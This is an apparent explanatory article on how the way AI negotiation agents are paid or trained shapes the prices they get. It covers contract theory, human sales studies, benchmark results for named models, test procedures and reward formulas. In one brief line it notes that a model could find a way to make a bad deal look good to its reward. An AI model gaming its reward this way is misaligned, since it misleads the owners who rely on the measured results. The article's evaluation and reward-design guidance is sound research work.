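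A model trained on a $260 threshold rarely meets these conditions. A stranger on Facebook Marketplace cannot inspect its reward, and the owner can usually send it new instructions during the negotiation. The agent can write that it may not go below $260, but human sellers say this too, so the buyer may not believe it. The agent still refuses offers from $200 to $259, without the benefit of the buyer knowing why.

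A company could make its agent's threshold a more credible commitment by publishing it and refusing to let users change it, but doing so could also keep prices high for everybody else. In Merzoni's model, two competing firms use visible managerial contracts to coordinate and maximize their joint profit. Many sellers using the same agent with a published threshold might achieve something similar at buyers' expense.

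### Why shares hold up better

Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, gave an early argument for paying a constant share. In their model, an agent works over a period, watches the results accumulate and adjusts its effort in response. The agent dislikes risk equally at every level of wealth. Under these assumptions, the best contract pays a fixed sum plus a constant fraction of the total result.

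A threshold performs badly in this setting because the agent can see how close it is to reaching it. Suppose an agent sells ten bicycles, each with a zone from $200 to $300, and earns a bonus if the total surplus reaches $500. If it has made $500 after nine sales, it can sell the last bicycle at any acceptable price without affecting the bonus. If it has made $380, even a sale at $300 leaves it short. Only an agent that has made between $400 and $500 after nine sales has a reason to bargain over the tenth. With a constant share, the agent earns the same amount for an extra $10 on any bicycle.

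Language models act over several rounds and see how a negotiation is going, as the theory requires. But most training rewards cover one negotiation at a time, so a model has no running total to track. Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best share does not transfer, because the risk aversion in their proof has no clear counterpart in a model trained to achieve a higher average reward. Their argument about running totals does apply if a developer scores an agent on a month's combined sales or gives it a monthly goal.

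*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) shows that the best contract pays the agent a constant share of the result when the principal knows some of the agent's available actions, suspects there are others, and wants the best guaranteed result whatever those others are. This holds even though both parties are risk-neutral, and it assumes the agent has limited liability.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the agent keeps a fraction α of the surplus, and the owner knows of one tactic that brings an average surplus of *y*₀ at a cost to the agent of *c*₀. The agent can always use that tactic and earn α*y*₀ − *c*₀. It will switch to an unfamiliar tactic only if that pays at least as much. If the unfamiliar tactic brings an average surplus *y* at a cost of zero or more, then

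α*y* ≥ α*y*₀ − *c*₀, and so *y* ≥ *y*₀ − *c*₀/α.

The earlier buyer has offered $210 and would accept $250 with probability 0.8. Countering brings an average surplus of $40. If countering takes $2 worth of the agent's time and α is 25%, the average surplus cannot fall below $40 − $2/0.25 = $32, whatever other tactics the agent discovers. The owner keeps 75% of the surplus, which is at least $24 on average.

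A flat fee gives no such protection. Suppose the agent earns $10 for any sale at $200 or more. Countering earns it 0.8 × $10 − $2 = $6 on average. If it finds that it can sell the bicycle for $200 without haggling, it earns the full $10, and the owner has no surplus to pay the fee from.

Carroll's assumption about unknown actions fits a trained language model well, since nobody can list in advance every message it might write. For example, Liu and colleagues' buyer discovered its opening tactics during training. Limited liability matters less here, because with a fixed constant share the inequality above holds without it. It is needed to prove that no other contract does better.

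The model may also face no penalty for countering, unless the reward deducts for length or delay. Without a penalty, *c*₀ is zero and the inequality becomes *y* ≥ *y*₀ for any positive share. An agent that maximised such a reward perfectly would do at least as well as the best tactic its developer knew about. Training only approximates perfect maximisation, and the guarantee depends on measuring the surplus correctly, so it would fail if the model found a way to make a bad deal look like a good one.

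### Software salespeople and estate agents

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, examined deals at a leading seller of business software to study how salespeople respond when their commission rate rises with their sales for the quarter. The sales count restarted each quarter, so a deal could be worth much more to the salesperson in one quarter than in the next.

Suppose a salesperson earns a 5% commission on the first $1 million of a quarter's sales and 15% on everything beyond it. A $200,000 deal earns the salesperson $30,000 in a quarter that has already passed $1 million, but $10,000 early in the next one. The salesperson could cut the price by 30% to get the customer to sign now and still earn $21,000, but the company would lose $60,000 of revenue.

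Larkin found that the company's salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close, and he estimated the cost at 6% to 8% of the company's revenue. He checked whether the company was deliberately charging customers different prices and concluded that this did not explain the result. The salespeople earned commission at rising rates, so the study does not test a single pass-or-fail threshold, but it does show experienced negotiators giving away their employer's surplus to reach a higher commission rate. An agent with memory and a monthly sales goal could have a similar incentive to time its deals, but a model trained one negotiation at a time would not.

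An agent paid a share of the result can also sell too cheaply if the share is small. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared how American estate agents sell clients' homes and their own. The sellers typically paid a commission of about 6%, which was split between the two sides' agents and their firms, so the seller's agent kept roughly 1.5% of the price. If waiting raised the price by $10,000, the agent gained about $150, while the owner gained about $9,400 after commission. The agent also bore part of the cost of advertising and showing the house for longer.

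Levitt and Syverson studied nearly 100,000 home sales around Chicago, including about 3,300 in which an estate agent owned the home. After controlling for many characteristics of the homes, they found that the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100, of which a hired agent would keep about $167.

The agents did not choose at random which homes to own, so some of the difference could come from qualities of the homes that the data missed. Estate agents may also be more patient sellers. However, the gap was larger where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients, as one would expect if they were steering clients towards quick sales. The comparison comes closer than most to changing only the incentive, since agents in the same area receive a small share of the price when they sell a client's home and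 nearly all of it when they sell their own.

A commission's effect also depends on whether it is a share of the whole price or of the surplus. Estate agents earn a share of the whole price, including the part that just brings the owner up to the reservation price. With the buyer who has offered $210, countering brings an average price of 0.8 × $250 = $200, so an agent paid any constant share of the price would accept, while one paid a share of the surplus would counter. A developer who uses the sale price as the reward, and counts a failed negotiation as zero, creates the same bias towards closing.

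When the surplus share is the only term in the reward, GRPO trains a model the same way on 1.5% of it as on 100%. The percentage matters only when the reward includes another term, such as Tabacof and Joglekar's delay penalty. With that penalty and the full surplus share, a sale at $280 in round twelve still scores far more than a sale at $205 in round nine. With 1.5% of the surplus share, the slower sale scores −0.038 and the quicker one 0.001, so the model would learn to take the quicker sale, much as a hired estate agent might.

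### What companies charge and what reaches the model

Human negotiators often charge a percentage of the transaction. Shahidi and colleagues attribute the high fees in adversarial negotiations to the scarcity of the best people and the extraordinary effort that strong incentives produce. Neither explanation applies easily to AI agents, because software is easy to copy and an AI agent gets no benefit from being paid.

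Rocket Money, a budgeting app whose staff negotiate customers' bills, has let customers choose to pay between about a third and 60% of the first year's savings. This gives the company a reason to seek a larger reduction. Purplebricks, a British online estate agency, built its business on a fixed fee that home sellers owed whether or not the house sold. That fee gave the company little direct financial reason to push for a better price, or even to complete the sale, though it still had its reputation to protect.

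A fee on savings can reward a worse deal than the customer could get elsewhere, because companies usually measure savings from the customer's current bill. Suppose a customer pays $90 a month for internet access and could switch to an equally good plan at $60. A negotiator who gets the bill down to $75 can claim savings of $180 over the first year and, at 40%, charge $72, even though the customer would have done better to switch.

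Shahidi and colleagues expect companies to price AI agents in several ways. An agent might be free and carry advertising, or come bundled with a phone or a delivery service. Companies might also charge a subscription, plus a fee for each request or token. If better bargaining requires more computing, prices could rise with the stakes of the transaction.

These arrangements affect how much bargaining a company is willing to pay for. In the $210 example, countering raises the owner's expected surplus by $30. A company that takes 25% of the surplus expects to gain $7.50 from the counter, so it would spend $0.50 on the computing needed to make it. A company that earns a flat $5 for each completed sale would lose the $0.50 by countering and risk losing the $5. A company that charges by the token gains from longer talks whether or not they improve the price.

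Ownership of the agent adds another conflict of interest. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring to a marketplace from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the marketplace provides as a bowling alley lends shoes. A marketplace's own agent has better access to its data and tools but may steer users towards outcomes that suit the marketplace. If the marketplace earns money on every completed sale, it may prefer a certain sale at $205 to a likely one at $280, even when the user pays nothing for the agent.

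But none of these fees acts on the model directly. When a company changes from a flat fee to a share of savings, the model keeps the same weights and bargains the same way until something else changes. The company might retrain it with a different reward, rewrite its instructions, or allow it more rounds and more computing. The company could also tell the model about the fee, but the effect would depend on how its training had taught it to respond to such statements. A user can learn something about the company's motives from its fee, but has to look at the agent's deals to learn how it bargains.

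## Testing whether an agent settles near the user's limit

A tester who sets both sides' reservation prices in a simulated negotiation can work out exactly how much of the available surplus an agent captured. The test needs no knowledge of how the agent was built, so it works on a model the tester trained and on one bought from a company. The steps are:

1. Write several hundred cases, each with an item, a reservation price for the agent and another for the counterpart. Leave a zone of possible agreement in about two thirds of them. Make the rest no-deal cases, including near misses such as a seller who needs $200 and a buyer who will pay $190.
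2. Give the agent its own limit but not the counterpart's. Run every agent under comparison on the same cases against the same counterparts, as buyer and as seller if users will need both.
3. Log every offer, acceptance and refusal with its price.
4. In the cases where a deal was possible, calculate the deal rate, the surplus share and their product, overall surplus capture. Count how often the agent took the first offer its limit allowed.
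5. In all cases, count the offers and deals that went beyond the agent's own limit. In the no-deal cases, count every deal.
6. Plot the deal prices against the agent's reservation prices.

### How a 99% deal rate can hide poor bargaining

Suppose two agents sell bicycles in the same 300 cases. In 200 of them the owner's limit is $200 and the buyer's is $300, and in the other 100 no deal is possible. These results are invented:

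| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Deals in the 200 possible cases | 198 (99%) | 180 (90%) |
| Average surplus share of those deals | 10% | 55% |
| Overall surplus capture | 9.9% | 49.5% |
| Took the first acceptable offer | 170 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Deals below the owner's limit in the 100 no-deal cases | 7 | 0 |

Agent A does better under the binary criterion, with 198 passing sales to agent B's 180. But A's sales averaged $210 and B's averaged $255, so A earned the owners a total of $1,980 above their limits and B earned them $9,900.

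Real models differ in the same way, though less dramatically. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on TERMS-Bench, where the counterpart is a program with known rules. In each case, the program draws a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Formulas then determine how likely it is to accept an offer, what it offers in return and when it walks away. A language model puts each move into words but cannot change it. Every agent faced the same 1,800 cases, 1,200 of which allowed a deal.

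The table shows six of the models and a simple rule that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison. With each offer, the rule moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit.

| Agent | Deal rate | Surplus share | Overall surplus capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
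| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| 30% rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

Among the models that closed at least 97% of possible deals, overall capture ranged from 0.522 for Doubao to 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6, even though Doubao had the highest deal rate of all 13 models. The 30% rule matched Doubao's deal rate, so a nearly perfect deal rate doesn't require a language model.

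However, no model in that group settled close to its limit on average. Doubao's 52% corresponds to a bicycle sale at about $252. TERMS-Bench therefore shows that deal rate is a poor guide to price, but not that strong models routinely sell for $205.

The ranking also stayed largely the same when Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products, which made the zone of possible agreement roughly ten times narrower relative to the range of allowed prices. Across the 11 models they retested, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order.

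A larger test can detect smaller differences between agents. With 1,200 possible deals, the 95% intervals around most of these capture figures are about 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points either way. With 200 possible deals, they would widen to about 3.5 points if results varied as much. A test of that size could still separate Claude Opus 4.6 from GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which captured 63.9%.

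Averaging percentages can also hide lost money. If an agent captures $5 of a possible $10 on one sale and $10 of a possible $1,000 on another, its average surplus share is 25.5%, but it has captured only 1.5% of the available dollars. A tester should therefore also divide the total dollars captured by the total available.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test in an extension where agents traded goods for profit. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29% of the profit available, the best simple rule missed 50%, and GPT-4o-mini missed 80%. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of the cases and lost money on about a third of the deals it closed. Average profit margins would not have shown this, because the weakest agents had similar margins.

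### Plotting prices against the limit

Averages don't show whether the price follows the limit the user gives. A tester can check this by keeping the buyer's limit at $300 and changing only the owner's. The table shows three imaginary agents.

| Owner's limit | Sells just above the limit | Splits the difference | Holds out for $280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $125 | $210 | $280 |
| $160 | $165 | $230 | $280 |
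| $200 | $205 | $250 | $280 |
| $240 | $245 | $270 | $280 |

On a plot of sale price against limit, the first agent's line rises $1 for every $1 increase in the limit. The second agent's line rises half as steeply, and the third's is flat. An owner who gives the first agent a low minimum to avoid missing a sale will therefore get a low price even from an eager buyer.

The slope can mislead if the gap between price and limit isn't also reported. An agent that always sold for 1.4 times its limit would get $168 at a limit of $120 and $280 at a limit of $200. Its line would be steeper than the first agent's, but its prices would be well above the limit. Every buyer must also be able to afford every limit in the comparison. If some buyers will pay at most $180, they drop out when the owner's limit rises to $200, and the average price of closed deals rises even if the agent bargains as before.

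Bergemann and colleagues checked for a related pattern by dividing their results into five groups by reservation price. As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 kept between 44% and 50% of the surplus in every group. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 17% in the group with the lowest reservation prices and 30% in the group with the highest. The researchers attribute the rise to the wider zones of possible agreement for expensive items, which leave more room for weak bargaining. A test using only cars and laptops would have overstated how well Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained for cheap goods.

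### Accepting too early and bargaining without success

An agent can settle near the user's limit because it accepted the first offer within that limit or because it bargained hard and failed to get a better price. The final price may be the same in both cases, so the tester has to examine the agent's moves during the negotiation.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in 2026, scores both the deal an agent reaches and how it negotiates. In its marketplace test, the agent buys one product from a seller, and there is always a range of prices both sides would accept. *Outcome optimality* is the buyer's share of the surplus, from 0 at the buyer's limit to 1 at the seller's. *Due diligence* is the fraction of the agent's decisions that match what a fixed reference policy would do in the same position. The reference policy gathers information first, opens with a price that favours the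 user and concedes only after trying better options.

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers, always against a seller run by Gemini 3 Flash. The buyers closed almost every deal, but their outcome scores clustered at or near zero, which means they paid close to the user's limit. GPT-4.1 mostly didn't bargain properly, scoring below 0.5 for both outcome and diligence in 95% of the marketplace tasks. In roughly 90% of tasks, the other three bargained properly, scoring at least 0.5 for diligence, but still got a poor price.

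Microsoft also compared a basic prompt, which described the agent's role and tools, with a "defensive" one that also told the agent to consult every available source and press for the best possible outcome for its user. The defensive prompt raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.12 in the marketplace, which would be $12 on a bicycle with a $100 zone. GPT-4.1 barely improved, and the other two models' gains were in between. According to Microsoft's summary of the benchmark, most models remained at or near zero even with defensive prompting.

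In a second test, agents scheduled meetings with someone whose preferences were the reverse of the user's. Defensive prompting raised GPT-5.4's score on this test by 0.21. The models did better overall than in the marketplace, and Gemini 3 Flash showed good diligence and got a good outcome in 90% of the scheduling tasks. The weak marketplace results therefore don't show that these models can't defend a user's interests.

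The seller in Microsoft's marketplace always opens above the buyer's limit, so accepting the first offer would breach it. It is more useful to count how often the agent accepts the first offer *within* its limit. Microsoft's often-quoted first-proposal acceptance rate, which reached 93% at its highest, comes from an earlier simulated market in which agents could compare several offers. It measures a failure to look at alternatives more than a failure to haggle. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which describes that simulation, reports that responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

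Microsoft's outcome score gives zero both to a purchase exactly at the buyer's limit and to one above it. A group of zeros could therefore mix expensive but acceptable deals with breaches of the limit, so the procedure above counts breaches separately.

### How much the counterpart matters

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results from an adapted version of Microsoft's marketplace. GPT-4.1 captured 80% of the surplus as a buyer, GPT-5.2 captured 73% and GPT-5.5 captured 98.5%. GPT-4.1 appears in both studies, so most of the difference must come from the set-up, such as the seller's behaviour or the instructions. The near-zero scores in Microsoft's version therefore show how those models did against one seller under one set of rules, rather than a fixed property of the models.

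The adapted version also makes agents easier to tell apart. A small model with 4 billion parameters captured only 17% before Hua and colleagues trained it. When every agent scores close to zero, a tester can't rank them or see whether a change has helped.

The tournament by Bergemann and colleagues shows how much a single choice of counterpart can matter. Its 15,000 negotiations covered every pairing of the five models, including each model against a copy of itself, on the same 600 listings, 400 of which allowed a deal. These are the averages over all five opponents in the cases where a deal was possible:

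| Model | Buyer's surplus share | Buyer's overall capture | Seller's surplus share | Seller's overall capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

o3's larger share of the surplus didn't cost it deals. It also had the highest deal rates, 98.0% as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller, while Gemini 2.5 Flash closed only 86.4% of possible purchases.

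The buyer results behind these averages ranged from 11.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash against o3 to 61.8% for o3 against DeepSeek-V3, a difference of about $50 on a $100 zone. Sellers did better almost everywhere, which Bergemann and colleagues link to the rule that the seller names the first price. Even against a copy of itself, o3 took 67.7% as the seller. So 47% is a strong result for a buyer in this tournament, even though 50% would be weak for a seller.

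The ranking can also change with the counterpart. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models bargain over supply contracts. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer kept an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models, although it was one of the best at creating value for the pair.

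A tester should therefore use several counterparts, including at least one with fixed rules. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) also uses a scripted counterpart, so it can check how an agent treats its user's interests without using another model as a judge. It is just as useful to run a simple rule in place of the agent and compare the results. If a 30% concession rule captures 40% of the surplus against some seller and the agent captures 5%, the agent is bargaining badly. If the rule also captures 5%, the seller is probably tough. Testers who want to start from existing code can run Microsoft's *Social Reasoning Bench* on their own model and modify the benchmark freely.

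### Deals that should not have happened

Breaches are rare in most recent tests, which makes them easy to miss. In the tournament, every model broke its limit in fewer than 1% of the cases where a deal was possible. In the no-deal cases, GPT-4.1 as a seller accepted a price below its limit 2.3% of the time. At that rate, a tester who ran 100 no-deal cases would have about a one in ten chance of seeing no breach.

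An aggressive counterpart sharply raised the breach rate. When o3 was the buyer in the no-deal cases, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%. o3 itself almost never breached its limit. An agent that looks safe against mild counterparts may therefore give way to an aggressive one, and a company won't discover this if it tests only with polite buyers.

Liang and Xu found a much larger problem among less capable models. The weakest of their three tiers agreed to contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and 0% for the top tier. Their agents had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and estimate profit under uncertain demand. This is harder than comparing a price with a limit, so the risk is probably lower than 19.2% for someone selling a bicycle. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check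 for weaker models, and a price check would be simpler to build.

Counting only completed deals can miss offers that went past the agent's limit but were refused. In the no-deal cases of TERMS-Bench, GLM-5.1 sometimes went past its own limit, but none of those negotiations ended in agreement, so its false-deal rate was zero even though a real buyer might have accepted.

### When a better price takes longer

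Overall surplus capture doesn't account for how long the agent took. If delay hurts the user, they may be better off with a slightly worse price today than a good one next week.

Liang and Xu accounted for delay in their experiment with a *discount factor*, a number below one that shrinks the gain with every extra round. With a factor of 0.9, an $80 surplus reached in round four is worth 0.9³ × $80, or about $58, which is less than a $60 surplus reached in round one. Liang and Xu told both agents the discount factors and the formulas for their payoffs.

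The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the best possible joint surplus before discounting for delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational agents in the game-theoretic equilibrium that Liang and Xu used as a benchmark. After discounting, the agents kept 66.2% of the possible surplus, compared with 96.4% in the benchmark. The agents lost 21% to 34% of the possible surplus to delay alone, depending on the discount factors.

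Discounting also changed which models looked best. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both realised 98.7% of the joint surplus before discounting. Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds and kept 50.8% after discounting, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%.

These losses depend on discount factors that the researchers chose. Liang and Xu call them a stress test and point out that a round between two language models takes seconds. For a consumer agent, the tester should log the actual time and computing cost and subtract their dollar value from the user's surplus. In the tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro took 1.35 more rounds as a buyer than Gemini 2.5 Flash and captured 22.4 percentage points more of the surplus. With a $100 bargaining zone, the slower model would be the better choice unless each extra round cost the user more than about $17.

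### Finding out why an agent falls short

An agent might sell for $230 because it misjudges what the buyer will pay. It might judge the odds correctly but be unsure of this particular buyer's limit, or it might know the limit and still bargain badly. Zhang and colleagues separate these causes by giving the agent more information and rerunning the same cases.

In the first rerun, they tell the agent the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits, given the negotiation so far. In the second, they tell it the actual traits, including the reservation price. They also calculate a reference strategy that is close to the best possible against their simulator.

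Suppose an agent earns an average of $50 in the ordinary test, $55 when given the correct probabilities and $80 when it knows the buyer's limit, while the reference strategy earns $90. The agent's shortfall is $40. Of this, $5 (12.5%) comes from poor inference, $25 (62.5%) from remaining uncertainty, and $10 (25%) from failing to use information the agent already has.

Failing to act on what it knew made up 98% of GPT-4o-mini's gap, so telling it the buyer's limit would help little. Claude Opus 4.6's gap was more evenly split, with 18% from inference, 53% from uncertainty and 29% from failing to act on what it knew. Claude Opus 4.7's gap came almost entirely from uncertainty. With full information it even beat the reference strategy, which is possible because the researchers computed that strategy on a simplified grid of prices. The reference is a useful benchmark for this simulator, but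 it isn't a true upper limit, and it doesn't measure how well a skilled person would do.

All 13 models also captured less surplus, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, when the counterpart's friendly or threatening wording gave genuine clues about its stance than when the wording was neutral. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made them bargain erratically. The agents' estimates of the counterpart's traits did not improve over ten rounds, even though every offer gave them new evidence.

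The rerun with the buyer's limit revealed is the most informative for someone worried about a pass-or-fail criterion. If an agent knows that the buyer will pay $300 and still sells for $205, ignorance of that limit can't explain the low price. But the rerun doesn't show whether the agent lacked the skill to get more or had no reason to try.

### What the results say about the criterion

Most of these agents had instructions to seek a good price. Bergemann and colleagues gave theirs a utility formula and tactics for maximising it. Liang and Xu gave theirs payoff formulas, and Microsoft's defensive prompt included an instruction to seek the best outcome. TERMS-Bench is a partial exception, because Zhang and colleagues gave the agent only a reservation price as a hard limit and left the rest of its bargaining behaviour open. None of the experimenters told agents that every acceptable deal was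 equally good.

The low prices are evidence that models can settle near a user's limit, sometimes against instructions, but not that a binary criterion caused it. Developers mostly haven't disclosed the rewards they used to train the commercial models, and agreeable habits, weak bargaining skills or tough counterparts could all produce the same prices.

Small details of a prompt could also matter. Tabacof and Joglekar told both parties that any deal above their reservation value beats no deal, which is true for any seller whose limit is set correctly but also draws attention to closing a deal. Their experiment is otherwise a good model of how to isolate a cause, because they trained sellers with the same recipe and varied only model size and learning rate. They did not vary the reward.

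A brief search of preprints found no experiment that changes only the scoring criterion, though one may exist. For now, the link between pass-or-fail scoring and low prices is supported only by reasoning about incentives and training updates.

A tester could check the effect of a criterion in the instructions without training a model. The same model would play the same cases twice, once with a prompt that counts any sale at $200 or more as a success and once with a prompt that scores each dollar above $200. If results vary about as much as they do in TERMS-Bench, 200 cases per prompt in which a deal is possible would be enough to measure the difference in capture to within about five percentage points. The test wouldn't show what happens when a developer trains on those criteria, because training can build habits that a prompt doesn't.

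### When the counterpart's limit is unknown

In real sales, nobody can calculate the surplus share, but a tester can still learn a good deal from prices and random assignment.

One option is to replace the buyer's limit with the list price. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu and colleagues score a seller by (*p* − *c*)/(*l* − *c*), up to a maximum of one, where *p* is the deal price, *c* the seller's own cost and *l* the list price. If the owner lists the bicycle at $320 and uses the $200 limit as the cost, a sale at $280 scores 67% and a sale at $205 scores 4%. But the score depends on the list price. If the owner had listed the bicycle at $400, the same $280 sale would have scored 40%. The owner should therefore set the list price before choosing an agent, and the agent shouldn't be able to change it.

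In one of their tests, Hua and colleagues used a scale for buyers that ran from the list price to the buyer's target price. They also found that, before training, their small model opened below the buyer's target only 3% of the time. A buyer agent that opens at or above its target is unlikely to end up below it, and a tester can see this from the first message.

Random assignment lets an owner compare two agents without any scale. Suppose an owner has 200 similar bicycles, each with a $200 limit, and randomly assigns 100 to each agent. One agent sells 90 at an average of $215, and the other sells 80 at an average of $240. If unsold bicycles count as zero, the first agent earns an average surplus of $13.50 per listing and the second earns $32. The owner doesn't need to know the buyers' limits, because random assignment should make them similar across the two groups.

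The same method can test a single decision. Whenever a buyer offers about $210, the tester could make the agent accept a random half of the time and counter at $250 the other half. If 70 of 100 buyers accept the counter, 10 refuse it but stand by $210, and 20 leave, countering earns an average surplus of $36, compared with $10 for accepting. An agent that habitually accepts such offers therefore costs its users about $26 each time. The experiment directly measures how often buyers accept the counter or leave, so it also shows when holding out is a mistake.

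An owner can also check whether sale prices follow the stated limit. An owner whose real minimum is $180 could tell the agent $180 for some bicycles and $220 for others, again at random. If the typical sale price rises by about $40 with the higher minimum, the agent is probably settling just above the minimum it is given. With the higher minimum, the agent will also lose buyers who would have paid between $180 and $220, so the owner has to count unsold bicycles and compare the total surplus, measured from $180 in both groups.

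Occasionally the counterpart reveals something about its limit. If a buyer writes that $260 would be fine and the agent has already agreed to $230, the buyer's limit was at least $260. The agent therefore got at most 50% of the surplus, or $30 out of $60.

Failed negotiations are the hardest to judge. When a buyer walks away from a $230 asking price, the owner can't tell whether the agent lost someone who would have paid $220 or correctly refused someone who would never have gone above $150. A low deal rate in live use could mean either. To measure how often the agent walks away when it should, testers need simulated cases or paid volunteers who bargain with assigned limits.

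## Writing a reward that tracks the surplus captured

To train an agent to hold out for more than $205, a developer needs a formula that scores each finished negotiation. The developer has to choose the unit for measuring surplus, the score for no deal, the penalty for breaching the reservation price, the deduction for time taken, and how much each additional dollar adds to the score. Researchers who have trained bargaining agents made different choices, some of which would reward things the bicycle's owner doesn't want.

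### Three published formulas

Liu and colleagues trained their buyer on this reward:

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

*B* is the buyer's budget, *P* is the agreed price and *C* is the seller's cost. *B* and *C* are the two sides' reservation prices. If the budget is above the cost, *R* is the buyer's share of the surplus. Failed talks score 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required message format, the simulator ends the talks and assigns a reward of −1.

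The vertical bars keep the denominator positive, which matters in no-deal cases. Suppose the buyer can pay at most $180, the seller needs at least $200, and the buyer pays $210. Without the bars, the score would be −30/−20 = +1.5, which would reward the buyer for overpaying. With them, it is −1.5, which becomes −1 because Liu and colleagues limit scores to between −1 and 1. Their simulator never lets the seller sell below cost, so every purchase in a no-deal case scores exactly −1.

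In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu and colleagues trained a seller that bargains over one product with three buyers in separate conversations. Its reward for a deal is the list-price score that a tester can also use when the buyer's limit is unknown:

*R* = min{1, (*P* − *C*) / (*L* − *C*)}

Here *C* is the agent's own cost and *L* is the public list price. A negotiation that ends without a deal scores 0. The agent gets −1 if it offers or accepts a price below cost, writes to a buyer who has left, or breaks the message format.

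Bergemann and colleagues used a composite of four terms:

*R* = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + utility

Parsing is the fraction of the agent's messages that contain a readable command, and execution is the fraction of those commands that run successfully. Consistency starts at 1 and loses 0.5 if the agent accepts an offer worse than one it refused earlier, and another 0.5 if it proposes terms worse than ones the counterpart has already rejected. Utility is the surplus share if a deal closes within the agent's own limit, and 0 otherwise. The first three terms can add up to 1.5 and utility can add up to 1, so the total runs from 0 to 2.5. Bergemann and colleagues included the parsing and execution terms to give the model something to learn from early in training, when it rarely completes a good negotiation.

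### Scoring the bicycle

The next table applies these formulas to the bicycle, with the owner's limit at $200, the buyer's at $300 and a list price of $350. For a seller, the buyer formula becomes (*P* − 200)/100. The composite column assumes the agent wrote every command correctly and never went back on an earlier position.

| Outcome | Binary | Buyer formula, adapted | Multi-buyer formula | Composite |
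|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $190 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1.50 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Sale at $205 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.55 |
| Sale at $250 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Sale at $280 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 2.30 |
| Outcomes with equal scores | $190 and no deal; $205, $250 and $280 | none | none | $190 and no deal |

The composite gives the three good sales different scores, but it scores a sale at a $10 loss the same as walking away. The buyer formula and the multi-buyer formula rank all five outcomes as the owner would.

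The −1 for the $190 sale in the buyer column assumes that the agent proposed the price, since Liu and colleagues' rule covers proposals. If the agent accepted the buyer's offer of $190 and only the fraction applied, the score would be −0.10, which is still below the score for no deal.

Other outcomes tie even under the two better formulas. With the flat penalty, selling at $150 scores the same as selling at $190. The multi-buyer formula gives sales at $350 and $400 the same score.

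The composite's consistency term can favor refusing a sale that would benefit the owner. Suppose the agent refuses $230, and the buyer then drops to $220 and won't go higher. If the agent accepts $220, it loses 0.25 for inconsistency and gains a surplus share of 0.20, for a total of 1.45. Walking away scores 1.50, although the owner would be $20 better off with the sale.

### Dollars, surplus share or share of the list price

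Under GRPO, the choice of unit often makes no difference, because dividing every surplus in a group by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), a paper on training models to reach mutually acceptable answers through dialogue, describes GRPO's comparison within a group as a good fit for negotiation because it emphasises relative quality over the absolute size of the reward.

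The unit matters once the formula contains another term of fixed size. If a developer measures the reward in dollars and keeps the −1 penalty, selling at $190 scores only one dollar less than no deal. The same −1 is equivalent to losing $100 on the bicycle if the reward is measured in surplus share, or $150 if it is measured against the list price.

The reward's unit also matters if the training algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. A reward in dollars would then give a car with a $5,000 zone of possible agreement far more influence on the model than a keyboard with a $10 zone. A reward based on the share of surplus captured would give the two equal influence, even though users gain far more from good bargaining over the car.

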